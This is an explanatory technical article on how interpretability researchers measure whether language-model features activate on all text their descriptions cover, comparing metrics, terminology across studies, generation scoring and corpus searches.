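# Consistency scores for descriptions of model features: how often a described feature activates when it should

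## What a feature description claims and what consistency measures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network through its components. They attach short descriptions to a model's internal parts, such as "mentions of watermelon". Someone reading that description will naturally assume that the part is active whenever a text mentions watermelon. A consistency score tests this assumption by measuring the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the part.

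### Neurons, features and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which consists of two linear transformations with a non-linear function between them. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of that network. A neuron has one value for each token, called its activation, and under the survey's definition it fires when that value is positive.

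Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, a hypothesised arrangement in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

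To pull such combinations apart, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands. In symbols, the SAE approximates the list of neuron activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and fᵢ(x) is the nonnegative activation of feature i. Training penalises reconstruction error and total activation, so most of the fᵢ are zero on any one token. The model's feed-forward layer had 512 neurons, and the SAE the team studied most closely had 4,096 features.

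Here, "feature" means either a neuron or an SAE direction, since both yield one number per token and their descriptions can go wrong in the same ways. A feature is active when its activation exceeds a firing threshold, commonly zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a passage as activating a feature if the activation is above zero at any token position. Some SAEs have a higher threshold built in. For *Llama Scope*, a collection of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) add a threshold after training and set every activation below it to zero. An activating example is a passage on which the feature is active.

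### How an explainer writes a description

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Most large collections of descriptions since then have also been written by a language model, called the explainer. Researchers run a large body of text through the model being studied, record the feature's activation on every token, and select the passages where the activation is highest. The explainer reads those passages and describes what they have in common. In an example from Feldhus and Kopf, passages about childhood memories, the power of science and a rewarding career lead to the description "Personal experiences or opinions".

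The details differ from study to study. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for SAEs. Each example is a window of 21 tokens, ten on either side of a central one. Some windows come from the feature's highest activations, and others come from weaker activations, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen. The explainer receives fifteen windows with the active tokens in brackets and writes a short description of when the feature fires. *DECODE* (2026) samples more evenly, with five examples from each of four bands of activation strength. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a feature has one activation for a whole 128-token context, and the explainer is prompted to give a single general pattern in at most 30 words.

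In all these procedures, the explainer summarises passages on which the feature fired. It gets no passages that fit the emerging pattern but left the feature inactive, so it has no evidence that a description is too broad. Explainers are known to write over-broad summaries, a fault Bills and colleagues noted in 2023.

### Two claims, two rates

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpret a description as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that the description picks out. That is two claims in one phrase, and they can fail separately. "All" means that when the concept is present, the feature activates. "Only" means that when the feature activates, the concept is present. Each has a rate, and both rates are conditional probabilities over some collection of passages:

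Consistency = P(feature activates | passage fits the description)

Activation specificity = P(passage fits the description | feature activates)

Suppose the collection holds 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 fit the description. The feature activates on 600 of those and on 300 others.

| | Feature activates | Feature does not activate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passage fits the description | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
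| Passage does not fit | 300 | 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

The top row gives a consistency of 600 / 1,000 = 0.60, and the left-hand column gives an activation specificity of 600 / 900 = 0.67. The two rates have the same numerator, and most of the confusion in the literature comes from mixing up their denominators. Plain accuracy would not be useful here, because predicting the feature's state from the description would be right on 99,300 of the 100,000 passages, but using a description that matched no passages would still be right on 99,100.

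Neither rate alone is enough to identify a good description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. The description "pet" scores 1 on both rates. "Animal" has an activation specificity of 1, since every activating picture shows an animal, but a consistency of 0.5, since the neuron activates on only three of the six animals. "Dog" has a consistency of 1, since the neuron activates on both dogs, but an activation specificity of 2/3, since one of the three activating pictures shows a cat.

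So it is easy to get a high consistency score by narrowing the description, or a high activation specificity by broadening it. Oikarinen and colleagues favour measures that penalise both faults, such as the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two rates. It is 0.63 in the table above. This is sensible advice for choosing between rival descriptions. The F1 score is less helpful to someone who has settled on a description and wants to know how it fails, because the score would be the same if there were 300 misses and 400 stray activations instead of the reverse.

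### Why activating examples cannot show the misses

A careful person who inspects all 900 activating passages in the example will find the 300 that do not fit the description and may well amend it. They will not find any of the 400 misses, because a miss is a passage on which the feature did not activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) write in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating examples show "what a feature does but not what it fails to do".

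More effort of the same kind does not help. Keep the 900 activating passages as they are and change only the number of misses. With no misses at all, consistency is 1. With 400 it is 0.60, and with 9,400 it is 0.06. In all three cases the inspector reads the same passages and arrives at the same activation specificity of 0.67. Bayes' rule shows which piece of information is lacking:

consistency = activation specificity × P(feature activates) / P(passage fits the description)

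With the numbers from the table, that is 0.667 × 0.009 / 0.010 = 0.60. The inspector can estimate the activation specificity from the examples, and whoever ran the model over the corpus knows how often the feature activates. Estimating how common the concept is requires passages outside the activating set.

Adding a few random passages hardly changes this. Only 400 of the 99,100 non-activating passages in the example are misses, so ten drawn at random have about a 4 percent chance of including one. *DECODE* and many other studies add random non-activating passages when they compute a detection score, which is how accurately a language model, given only the description, separates activating from non-activating passages. When the concept is rare, such a sample mostly tests whether the description wrongly covers unrelated text. To find more than a few misses, a researcher has to start from the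 description and find or write passages that fit it.

Bricken and colleagues did this for a few features by choosing concepts that a simple program can recognise. One feature in their SAE activates on Arabic script, which has its own Unicode blocks. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation is above 5. These figures measure activation specificity. Calculating the feature's consistency also requires knowing how often it is active overall.

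Because the team could identify Arabic text independently, they could also look at places where the feature should have been active and was not. In a set of random examples, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another Arabic feature fired on those five. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main feature also tends to stay inactive on the first, so a count by token would record misses that a count by passage would not. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the script test was 0.74, which Bricken and colleagues call substantial, but a correlation combines the two rates and does not give either one.

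"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that its features were chosen because they are easy to analyse. No comparably simple program can recognise text about fantasy games, which is the paper's example of a harder case. The paper also reports testing specificity more carefully than sensitivity, because high specificity rules out polysemanticity. That was the right priority for its question, which was whether SAE features are purer than neurons. It probably also helps explain why so many later studies measure only how well a description fits the activating examples.

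### Precision, recall and other names for the two rates

In standard statistical terms, consistency is either recall or precision, depending on whether the feature or the description is treated as the test. Recall is the share of true cases that a test detects, and precision is the share of its positive results that are correct. If the feature is the test and the concept is the truth, consistency is recall, because the feature activates on 600 of the 1,000 passages that fit the concept. If the description is the test and the feature's activity is the truth, consistency is precision, because the description predicts activation on 1,000 passages and 600 of those predictions are correct.

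Huang et al. and Oikarinen et al. both treat the description as the predictor, so their "precision" is consistency and their "recall" is activation specificity. A researcher who thinks of the feature as a detector of, for example, harmful requests will use the two words the other way round. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only "recall of 0.50" can't tell which claim has failed.

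Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with a simulation score of at least 0.8. This score is the correlation between a feature's real activations and those that a language model predicts from the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, meaning that the neurons activated on about two thirds of the test sentences that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the text that activated them fitted. For example, one neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not on "Thursday", and it also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia. These neurons came from the best-scoring 0.6 percent of the model, so the average description in that collection is presumably worse. The numbers can't safely be applied to SAE features in current models, because neurons are more polysemantic than SAE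 features.

Bricken and colleagues call consistency "sensitivity" and the converse rate "specificity". Their "sensitivity" matches medical usage, but their "specificity" does not. In medicine, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, which corresponds to 98,700 / 99,000, or 0.997, in the example. For a rare concept, that number is close to 1 whatever the feature does, so the converse rate, which is informative, is called "activation specificity" to distinguish it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, follow the same usage as Bricken and colleagues. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each chosen feature against its description and used the grades as a measure of specificity.

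*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2019), an early study of image classifiers, uses the word "consistency" for the opposite rate. Its concern was neurons that seem to detect parrots but also respond to doctored images of something else. It defines the consistency between a neuron and a concept as the probability that an image contains the concept, given that the image activates the neuron. This is activation specificity, which is 0.67 in the example, not 0.60. The paper then combines the values for all concepts into one number per neuron, giving extra weight where two concepts are close in meaning. The averages are tiny, 0.0296 for the last convolutional layer of the network VGG-16, and should not be read as proportions.

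In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) call activation specificity "match coverage". They ask a language model whether each of up to twelve activating examples matches the description, and compute the share that does.

| Study | Its name for consistency | Its name for activation specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |
| Huang and colleagues | precision | recall |
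| Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Dong and colleagues | none | consistency |
| Meng and colleagues | none | match coverage |

Some measures are similar to consistency but don't measure the same rate. Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples, without using a description. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) split the fit between feature and description into four measures, one of which, clarity, starts from the description, as consistency does. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reuses clarity, explains that a language model writes text to match the description, and clarity measures whether the feature's activations on that text are higher than on random text. Clarity compares rankings and uses no firing threshold, so a feature whose activation was always slightly higher on matching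 text, but never high enough to count as active, would have perfect clarity and a consistency of zero.

### What else goes by the name "consistency"

The most common source of confusion is a five-point rating of how clearly a feature's activating examples share a pattern. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses it to evaluate "activation consistency" in a blind rating of 100 features, and credits the scale to Cunningham and Conerly (2024). A 5 means a clear pattern with no deviating examples, a 3 means a clear pattern that quite a few examples do not fit, and a 1 means no discernible pattern. *ScopeSAE* (2026) still uses the same scale. Meng and colleagues have a language model give a similar rating and tell it to ignore the description, so the rating clearly concerns only the feature. A feature that activated on ten of the thousand passages that fit its description,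 and on nothing else, would get a 5 on this scale but have a consistency of 0.01.

A different group of papers asks whether an SAE comes out the same when someone trains it again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, hold the data and settings fixed, change only the random seed, and compare the resulting sets of feature directions. Their measure pairs each direction aᵢ from one run with one direction bᵢ from the other, chosen to make the overall agreement as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the n pairs:

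(1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features at a time, reach about 0.80 on language-model activations. Earlier work had found an overlap between runs as low as 30 percent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) measures "cross-seed feature consistency" in a similar way and also counts the features that have a match with a cosine above 0.7. These measures don't use descriptions, or any passages once training is over, so a feature could reappear in every run and still be inactive on the same 400 passages each time. Song and colleagues find that SAEs that agree more closely also receive more similar automatic descriptions, but they warn that a highly consistent set of features can still have plausible explanations that are unfaithful to the model.

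In work on image models, "consistency" usually refers to visual coherence. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) studies classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored prototypes. It counts a prototype as consistent if it lands on the same object part, such as a wing, in a large enough share of its category's test images. The score is the share of prototypes that pass, and it requires people to mark the parts by hand. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that a model's concepts need not match any part the annotators marked, and they propose a score that needs no annotations. For each image, they find the pixels responsible for a concept's activation and average the features that a separate vision model, DINOv2, assigns to those pixels. They compare these averages across pairs of images by cosine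 similarity and subtract the result for a random concept. They weight each pair by the concept's activation on both images. An image where the concept should have activated but didn't therefore has zero weight, so this score, like any other inspection of activating examples, doesn't measure how often the concept fails to activate when it should.

*ConceptSMILE* (2026), an auditing method for concept-based explanations, uses "consistency" to mean reproducibility. It repeats the same explanation procedure several times and reports how much each concept's importance varies, so a lower number is better.

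The last usage is the most similar to the one in this report. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) consider a classifier with an explanation for each prediction. They call the system consistent if inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. If two landscape photographs both have the explanation "contains a zebra", the classifier should label both "savannah" or neither. The score is the probability that a random input with the same explanation as a given input also gets the same prediction, averaged over all given inputs.

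The condition covers only inputs to which the system has assigned the explanation. If a third photograph contains a zebra but the system explains its label by the presence of a baobab tree, consistency in this sense excludes that photograph. Dasgupta and colleagues' separate measure, sufficiency, includes it because sufficiency covers every input of which the explanation is true, whether or not the system gave that explanation.

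Sufficiency corresponds to the consistency of a feature description. Here the prediction is whether the feature is active, and the explanation is the feature's description. For any activating passage, sufficiency is then the probability that the feature is active on a random passage that fits the description, which is 600 / 1,000 in the example. Dasgupta and colleagues caution that sufficiency depends on the distribution of inputs, and the same is true of consistency. An explanation that holds up on one collection may therefore need a fresh test on another. They give the example of an animal recogniser, whose explanation may reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

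## Testing a feature on newly written examples

The most direct way to measure consistency is to have a language model write passages that fit the description and count how many activate the feature. Researchers often call this generation scoring. It avoids searching a large corpus for the rare passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature. But the passages reflect how a language model writes about the concept, which may differ from how the concept appears in ordinary text.

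### From a description to a score

The writer, meaning the language model that produces the test passages, receives the description and a request for, say, ten sentences that should activate the feature. Researchers run each sentence through the model under study, record the feature's activation on every token and keep the highest value. The sentence counts as a success if that value exceeds a threshold τ. For N sentences s₁ to s_N,

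score = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[ maxₜ f(sₖ, t) > τ ]

Here f(sₖ, t) is the feature's activation on token t of sentence sₖ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten sentences activate the feature, the score is 0.7.

Researchers tested other network components this way before they tested SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 and 2024 that asked a model to generate activating examples and measured how strongly a network component responded. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested 300 descriptions of features from a GPT-2 SAE, with ten written examples for each. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the examples did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the writer was not good enough or that the descriptions left out context that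 the feature needs.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the score "generative accuracy" and set the threshold at half of the highest activation in the feature's top ten examples. They tested three models at four layers each, with ten features per layer. Their baseline was descriptions in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. The average score for these descriptions ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 and was below 0.4 in ten of the twelve model-layer combinations.

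The same descriptions did much better on a simulation score, which ranged only from 0.52 to 0.70. At layer 23 of the model Qwen3-4B, the simulation score was 0.65 and generative accuracy was 0.09. The individual averages are rough because they cover only ten features per layer, but this gap is large enough to need an explanation, and one feature from that layer suggests one. Its baseline description was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but when Han and colleagues tested sentences with "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed at zero. It responds to "can't". The simulation score comes from passages in which the feature was active to a high, medium or low degree, and in such passages a scorer looking for "n't" will mostly find "can't". A writer working from the same description will also produce sentences with "won't", "don't" and "isn't", which show that the description is too broad.

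### A low score can come from the description or the feature

When a writer creates examples from a description, the score tests the description and the feature together. A low score may occur because the feature is erratic, or because it responds reliably to something that the description gets slightly wrong. Comparing scores for different descriptions of the same features can show how much the description matters.

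He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tested 300 features in each of six layers this way. A writer produced ten sentences for each description, and a sentence succeeded if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia. The researchers compared Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by the small model GPT-4o-mini, with descriptions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and their own explainer, SAEExplainer.

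| Model and layer | Default | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

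Each row uses the same features throughout, so the differences within it come from the descriptions. In the first four rows, a stronger explainer raised the score by at least 0.18, so much of these features' apparent unreliability came from faults in their default descriptions. In most of the table, the sentences still failed to activate the features about half the time or more. It's unclear from these numbers whether the remaining failures are due to the descriptions, the features or the strict threshold.

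The wording of a description can affect its score, as one feature in Llama-3.1-8B shows. An early version of SAEExplainer described the feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten sentences written from that description activated it. After one round of further training, SAEExplainer described it as being about shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates, and this description scored 0.8. The final version of SAEExplainer specified shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancellations, and its description scored 1.0.

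Narrowing a description is an easy way to raise its consistency, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better description. If the feature also activates on the commissioning of merchant ships, the Royal Navy description is too narrow but keeps its perfect score. The risk is greater for this explainer because He and colleagues trained it to prefer descriptions whose written examples produced high activations. When they let it choose among more candidate descriptions during training, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. They describe this as a trade-off between maximum activation and broad semantic fidelity.

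One safeguard is to write a second set of passages that fall just outside the description. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. They call the share of the first set that activates the feature "activation coverage", which is consistency on written text, and the share of the second set that leaves it inactive "boundary rejection". For the ship feature, the second set could include a passage about a merchant ship entering service. If that passage activated the feature, the description would lose points for being too narrow.

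They applied this to 250 features from SAEs for the small model Gemma-2-2B. Their initial descriptions had an average coverage of 0.87 and a boundary rejection of 0.80. An automated agent then revised the descriptions, raising these figures to 0.94 and 0.93. When coverage is low, the agent's standard fix is to narrow the description, which by itself would tend to reduce boundary rejection. Since both figures rose, the revised descriptions were probably better, not just narrower.

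### Writing from examples to test the feature alone

Tian and colleagues test a feature without using its description. They give the writer the feature's activating examples and ask for more text of the same kind. They do this because an SAE feature is a learned approximation and may itself be flawed. A neuron is part of the model, so if its description fails to predict its behaviour, the description is wrong. With an SAE feature, the same failure could mean that the description is bad or that the feature doesn't activate on inputs it ought to cover, and a score based on the description can't distinguish the two.

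The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 activating examples for each feature, following the SAEBench procedure: 21-token excerpts, ten with the highest activations and five from the rest.
2. Show all 15 excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that activate the feature. The prompt tells the writer to keep whatever the examples have in common and to vary only what they vary.
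3. Run ten new texts through the model under study.
4. Report the share that activates the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

For a feature that responds to watermelon, the new texts might include a list of sorbet ingredients and a mention of a watermelon-eating competition. The team requests all ten texts at once because it found that separate requests produced less varied texts. GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as the larger GPT-4.1, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano did poorly.

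Sensitivity is, in effect, the consistency a feature would have under an ideal description, one that covered only text like the examples. If the actual description is too broad, its consistency can be much lower. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt alongside the examples, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They give no figure for the drop, but from reading samples they attribute it to descriptions that are sometimes too general and imprecise.

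The writer did worse with more information, which fits with what Paulo and colleagues found about how descriptions go wrong. An explainer given only a feature's strongest activations tends to write a specific description that misses the weaker ones. If it is given examples from the whole range, it can write a description too broad to be useful. A writer that follows a broad description will stray from the pattern in the examples.

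Running both tests on the same feature would help locate a fault. If nine of ten texts written from examples activate the feature but only two of ten written from the description do, the description needs revising. If both scores are low, a new description is unlikely to help much, unless the examples were unrepresentative.

### Which features the test leaves out

Before computing any scores, Tian and colleagues excluded features too rare to supply 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. They also excluded features that activated on fewer than 90 percent of their own examples once these were cut to about 21 tokens. Shortening a passage can remove context that the feature depends on, so without this rule, a low score might only mean that the texts were too short.

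These exclusions removed about 35 percent of features on average in the SAEBench collection, whose SAEs have 4,000 to 65,000 features. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they removed 51 percent of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent from those with a million. The results therefore describe fairly common features that respond to short stretches of text. A feature that tracks an argument over several paragraphs would probably have been excluded. The main comparisons between SAEs still held when the team used different cutoffs for the second rule.

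### Interpretable features with low sensitivity

The most detailed results are for one Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The team sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 remained after the exclusions. Most of these had high sensitivity, but scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between sensitivity and the automated interpretability score from SAEBench, a type of detection score. Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with how often the feature activates (−0.06) and with how closely its direction resembles that of its nearest neighbour (0.06). Some of the disagreement between sensitivity and interpretability came from the interpretability score, since features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores mostly looked interpretable when the team inspected them.

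The opposite disagreement, a high interpretability score with low sensitivity, matters more to anyone relying on descriptions. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (just under 2 percent) had 0.2 or less. These 82 features have excellent descriptions by the usual measure, but they fail to activate on at least half of the new texts that resemble their examples.

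Ten texts per feature give a coarse measurement, so chance could explain some of these cases. A feature that activates on 80 percent of suitable texts would still score 0.5 or less about 3 percent of the time. If all 1,347 features were like that, about 44 would end up in the low group by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the 23 lowest scores, because such a feature would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 tests. This calculation treats the ten texts as independent, but they all come from one request, so the real margin of error is somewhat wider.

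### Whether the failed texts really resemble the examples

A low score would be weak evidence that a feature is inconsistent if the writer had misunderstood the examples. Tian and colleagues checked for this with a blinded human evaluation of 102 texts, using only features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Annotators saw several activating examples and one other text, which they rated as "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated". They did not know whether the text was a real activating example, a text written for another feature, or a text written for this feature that had failed to activate it.

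The annotators rated 79 percent of the 62 failed texts as indistinguishable, compared with 83 percent of the 24 real examples. The difference is negligible, since changing the rating of one real example would move the 83 percent figure by four points. Only one failed text was rated "unrelated". The annotators rated all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated, so they were not simply being generous. One of the paper's authors helped with the annotation, although the blinding should have limited any bias.

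This is good evidence that most of the misses are real, meaning that a person would have expected the feature to activate. The misses may not be random, though, because the feature may follow a narrower rule that people don't notice when they compare short texts, as with the feature for "can't". Either way, someone who assumes that the feature covers the obvious concept will be wrong about the texts it misses.

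The team also checked whether the writer had copied phrases from the activating examples. New texts shared a run of at least five tokens with an activating example in 3.1 percent of pairs, slightly less than the 3.7 percent for pairs of activating examples. Copying long phrases therefore did not inflate the scores.

### Sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider

Researchers often train wider SAEs, which have more features, because they reconstruct the model's internal state more accurately and their features tend to get better interpretability scores. But sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. In Gemma Scope, Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. At a given width, SAEs that allow more features to be active at once had higher sensitivity.

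Wider SAEs may contain a different mix of common and rare features, so the team reweighted the features to give every SAE the same distribution of frequencies. Both trends remained. The team also found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs across the seven SAE designs in SAEBench, on Gemma-2-2B and on the smaller Pythia-160M. These designs include the Matryoshka SAE, which was meant to solve problems that arise with width. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one activates instead.

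### Comparing scores between studies

The averages from Tian and colleagues are far higher than most of the averages for descriptions, but what the writer sees is not the only difference between the studies.

| Study | What the writer works from | When a text counts as activating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 15 activating examples | any activation | 0.85–0.94 (Gemma Scope) |
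| Han and colleagues | a description | over half the maximum in the top ten examples | 0.09–0.75 (baseline) |
| He and colleagues | a description | over half the maximum on record | 0.16–0.38 (default) |
| Liu and colleagues | a description | above a threshold computed for each description | 0.87 (before revision) |

Counting any activation as a success is stricter than it sounds for Gemma Scope, because its SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, and the feature is active only above it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined such activations at one layer of Gemma-3-27B. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6 percent of active features were within 10 percent of it. But a text can activate a feature well above its threshold and still be far below half of the feature's highest activation, so it would succeed in the first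 row of the table and fail in the second or third.

The exclusions also favour the first row, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.3 doesn't isolate the effect of bad descriptions. The comparison by He and colleagues is better evidence of that effect because it changed only the descriptions.

### What written examples miss

Passages written for the test tend to be typical of the concept. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A writer given the overly broad description "the word 'stop'" might produce only sentences containing "don't stop". All of them would activate the feature, so the score would be 1 even though the feature does not activate on "stop" in "bus stop" or "full stop".

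Working from activating examples doesn't solve this, because the writer can only imitate the examples it gets. Liu and colleagues describe a Gemma-2-2B feature whose 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly involved the English word "the". When they ran almost every token in the model's vocabulary through the model, one at a time, 22 tokens activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. They included Italian forms of "in the", such as "nel" and "nella", which a writer imitating the 45 examples would have had no reason to try.

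The new texts can also be too similar to one another. Tian and colleagues found that 27.9 percent of pairs of texts written for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0 percent of pairs of activating examples. They consider the difference modest and attribute it to the writer's preference for common words and short phrases. Still, ten similar texts provide less information than ten unrelated ones, because if they all use the concept in the same way, the feature will tend to activate on nearly all of them or nearly none.

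Some differences between generated and natural text lower the score. The token meant to activate the feature often comes too early. In about 30 percent of the texts that Tian and colleagues generated, five or fewer tokens came before it. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts with longer lead-ins. Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the cause may be that the texts began with the intended trigger.

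Liu and colleagues studied a second feature that shows how strong this effect can be. None of the 255,994 tokens they tried activated it when placed alone at the start of a text, but 39, including "soundness" and "flawless", did when they followed the word "Despite".

Other differences raise the score. A writer trying to activate a feature may pack a sentence with triggers. He et al. describe a feature for the programming language Dart whose highest recorded activation was 80.6. A sentence written from their description mentioned a Dart file, the Dart core library and three Dart programming terms, and the feature's activation reached 135.5. Few people write like that, and a feature that activates on such a sentence may stay inactive on a passing mention of Dart.

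Even if every written passage were natural, the writer would still determine how often each phrasing appears. Suppose a feature activates on "don't stop" but not on "won't stop", and its description covers both. If nine of the writer's ten sentences use "don't stop" and one uses "won't stop", the score will be 0.9, but if the two phrases occur in a ratio of 60 to 40 in the text the model processes, the feature's consistency on that text is 0.6.

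## Testing a feature on existing text

Researchers can also look for fitting passages in existing text. A language model, called the scorer, reads passages from a corpus and judges which ones fit the description. The feature's consistency is the share of those fitting passages that activate it. With this method, different phrasings of the concept appear in their natural proportions. The scorer's task is also easier than writing examples, since it only has to recognise the concept rather than think of every way it can appear.

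Most published scores instead start from passages that activate the feature and add some random ones. Such a score can be high even when consistency is very low.

### Anthropic's search for missed passages

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* presented four features from SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The features' descriptions were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated how specific each feature's activations were to its description. The ratings were high for the strongest activations and fell as the activations got weaker. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

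The team had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates on matching text, because such text is hard to generate without bias and a feature may represent something more specific than its description. In one basic check, they tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It had the highest average activation of any feature on every version. This is an easy test, since the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is an especially clear example of text about its subject.

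Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a proper corpus search for the same four concepts:

1. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance to each from 0 to 10.
2. The team kept the snippets with a rating of at least 9.
3. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet on each snippet, inside a longer context of 2,048 tokens.
4. They counted the feature as active if its activation was above zero on any token of the snippet.

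Before the search, they compared ratings from several versions of Claude on a smaller sample. The versions' ratings mostly matched one another and human spot checks.

Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare for the search to produce enough snippets. The other three features were inactive on most of the snippets that fitted their descriptions, even though activity on a single token would have counted as active. The brain sciences feature did not activate on a passage about proteins that stop axons from growing through scar tissue, nor did the transit feature on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, or the tourist attractions feature on a documentary's account of Angkor Wat.

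The brain sciences miss probably occurred because the description used in the search, "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds", is too broad. The feature's strongest examples in *Scaling Monosemanticity* are mostly people talking about neuroscience books and courses, while the missed passage is technical biology. The description covers both, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right to give the passage a 10.

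The team also counted how many of the fitting snippets activated each feature in the SAE, to see whether other features did better. The three described features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1 to 10 percent, well below the features that activated most often. But those top features mostly weren't good matches for the concepts either. For brain sciences, the top feature seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of human subjects, and the team couldn't interpret the one for transit. Only the tourist attractions search found a good candidate, a feature for the history of such attractions. It activated on every snippet rated 9 or higher, but not on all the lower-rated ones.

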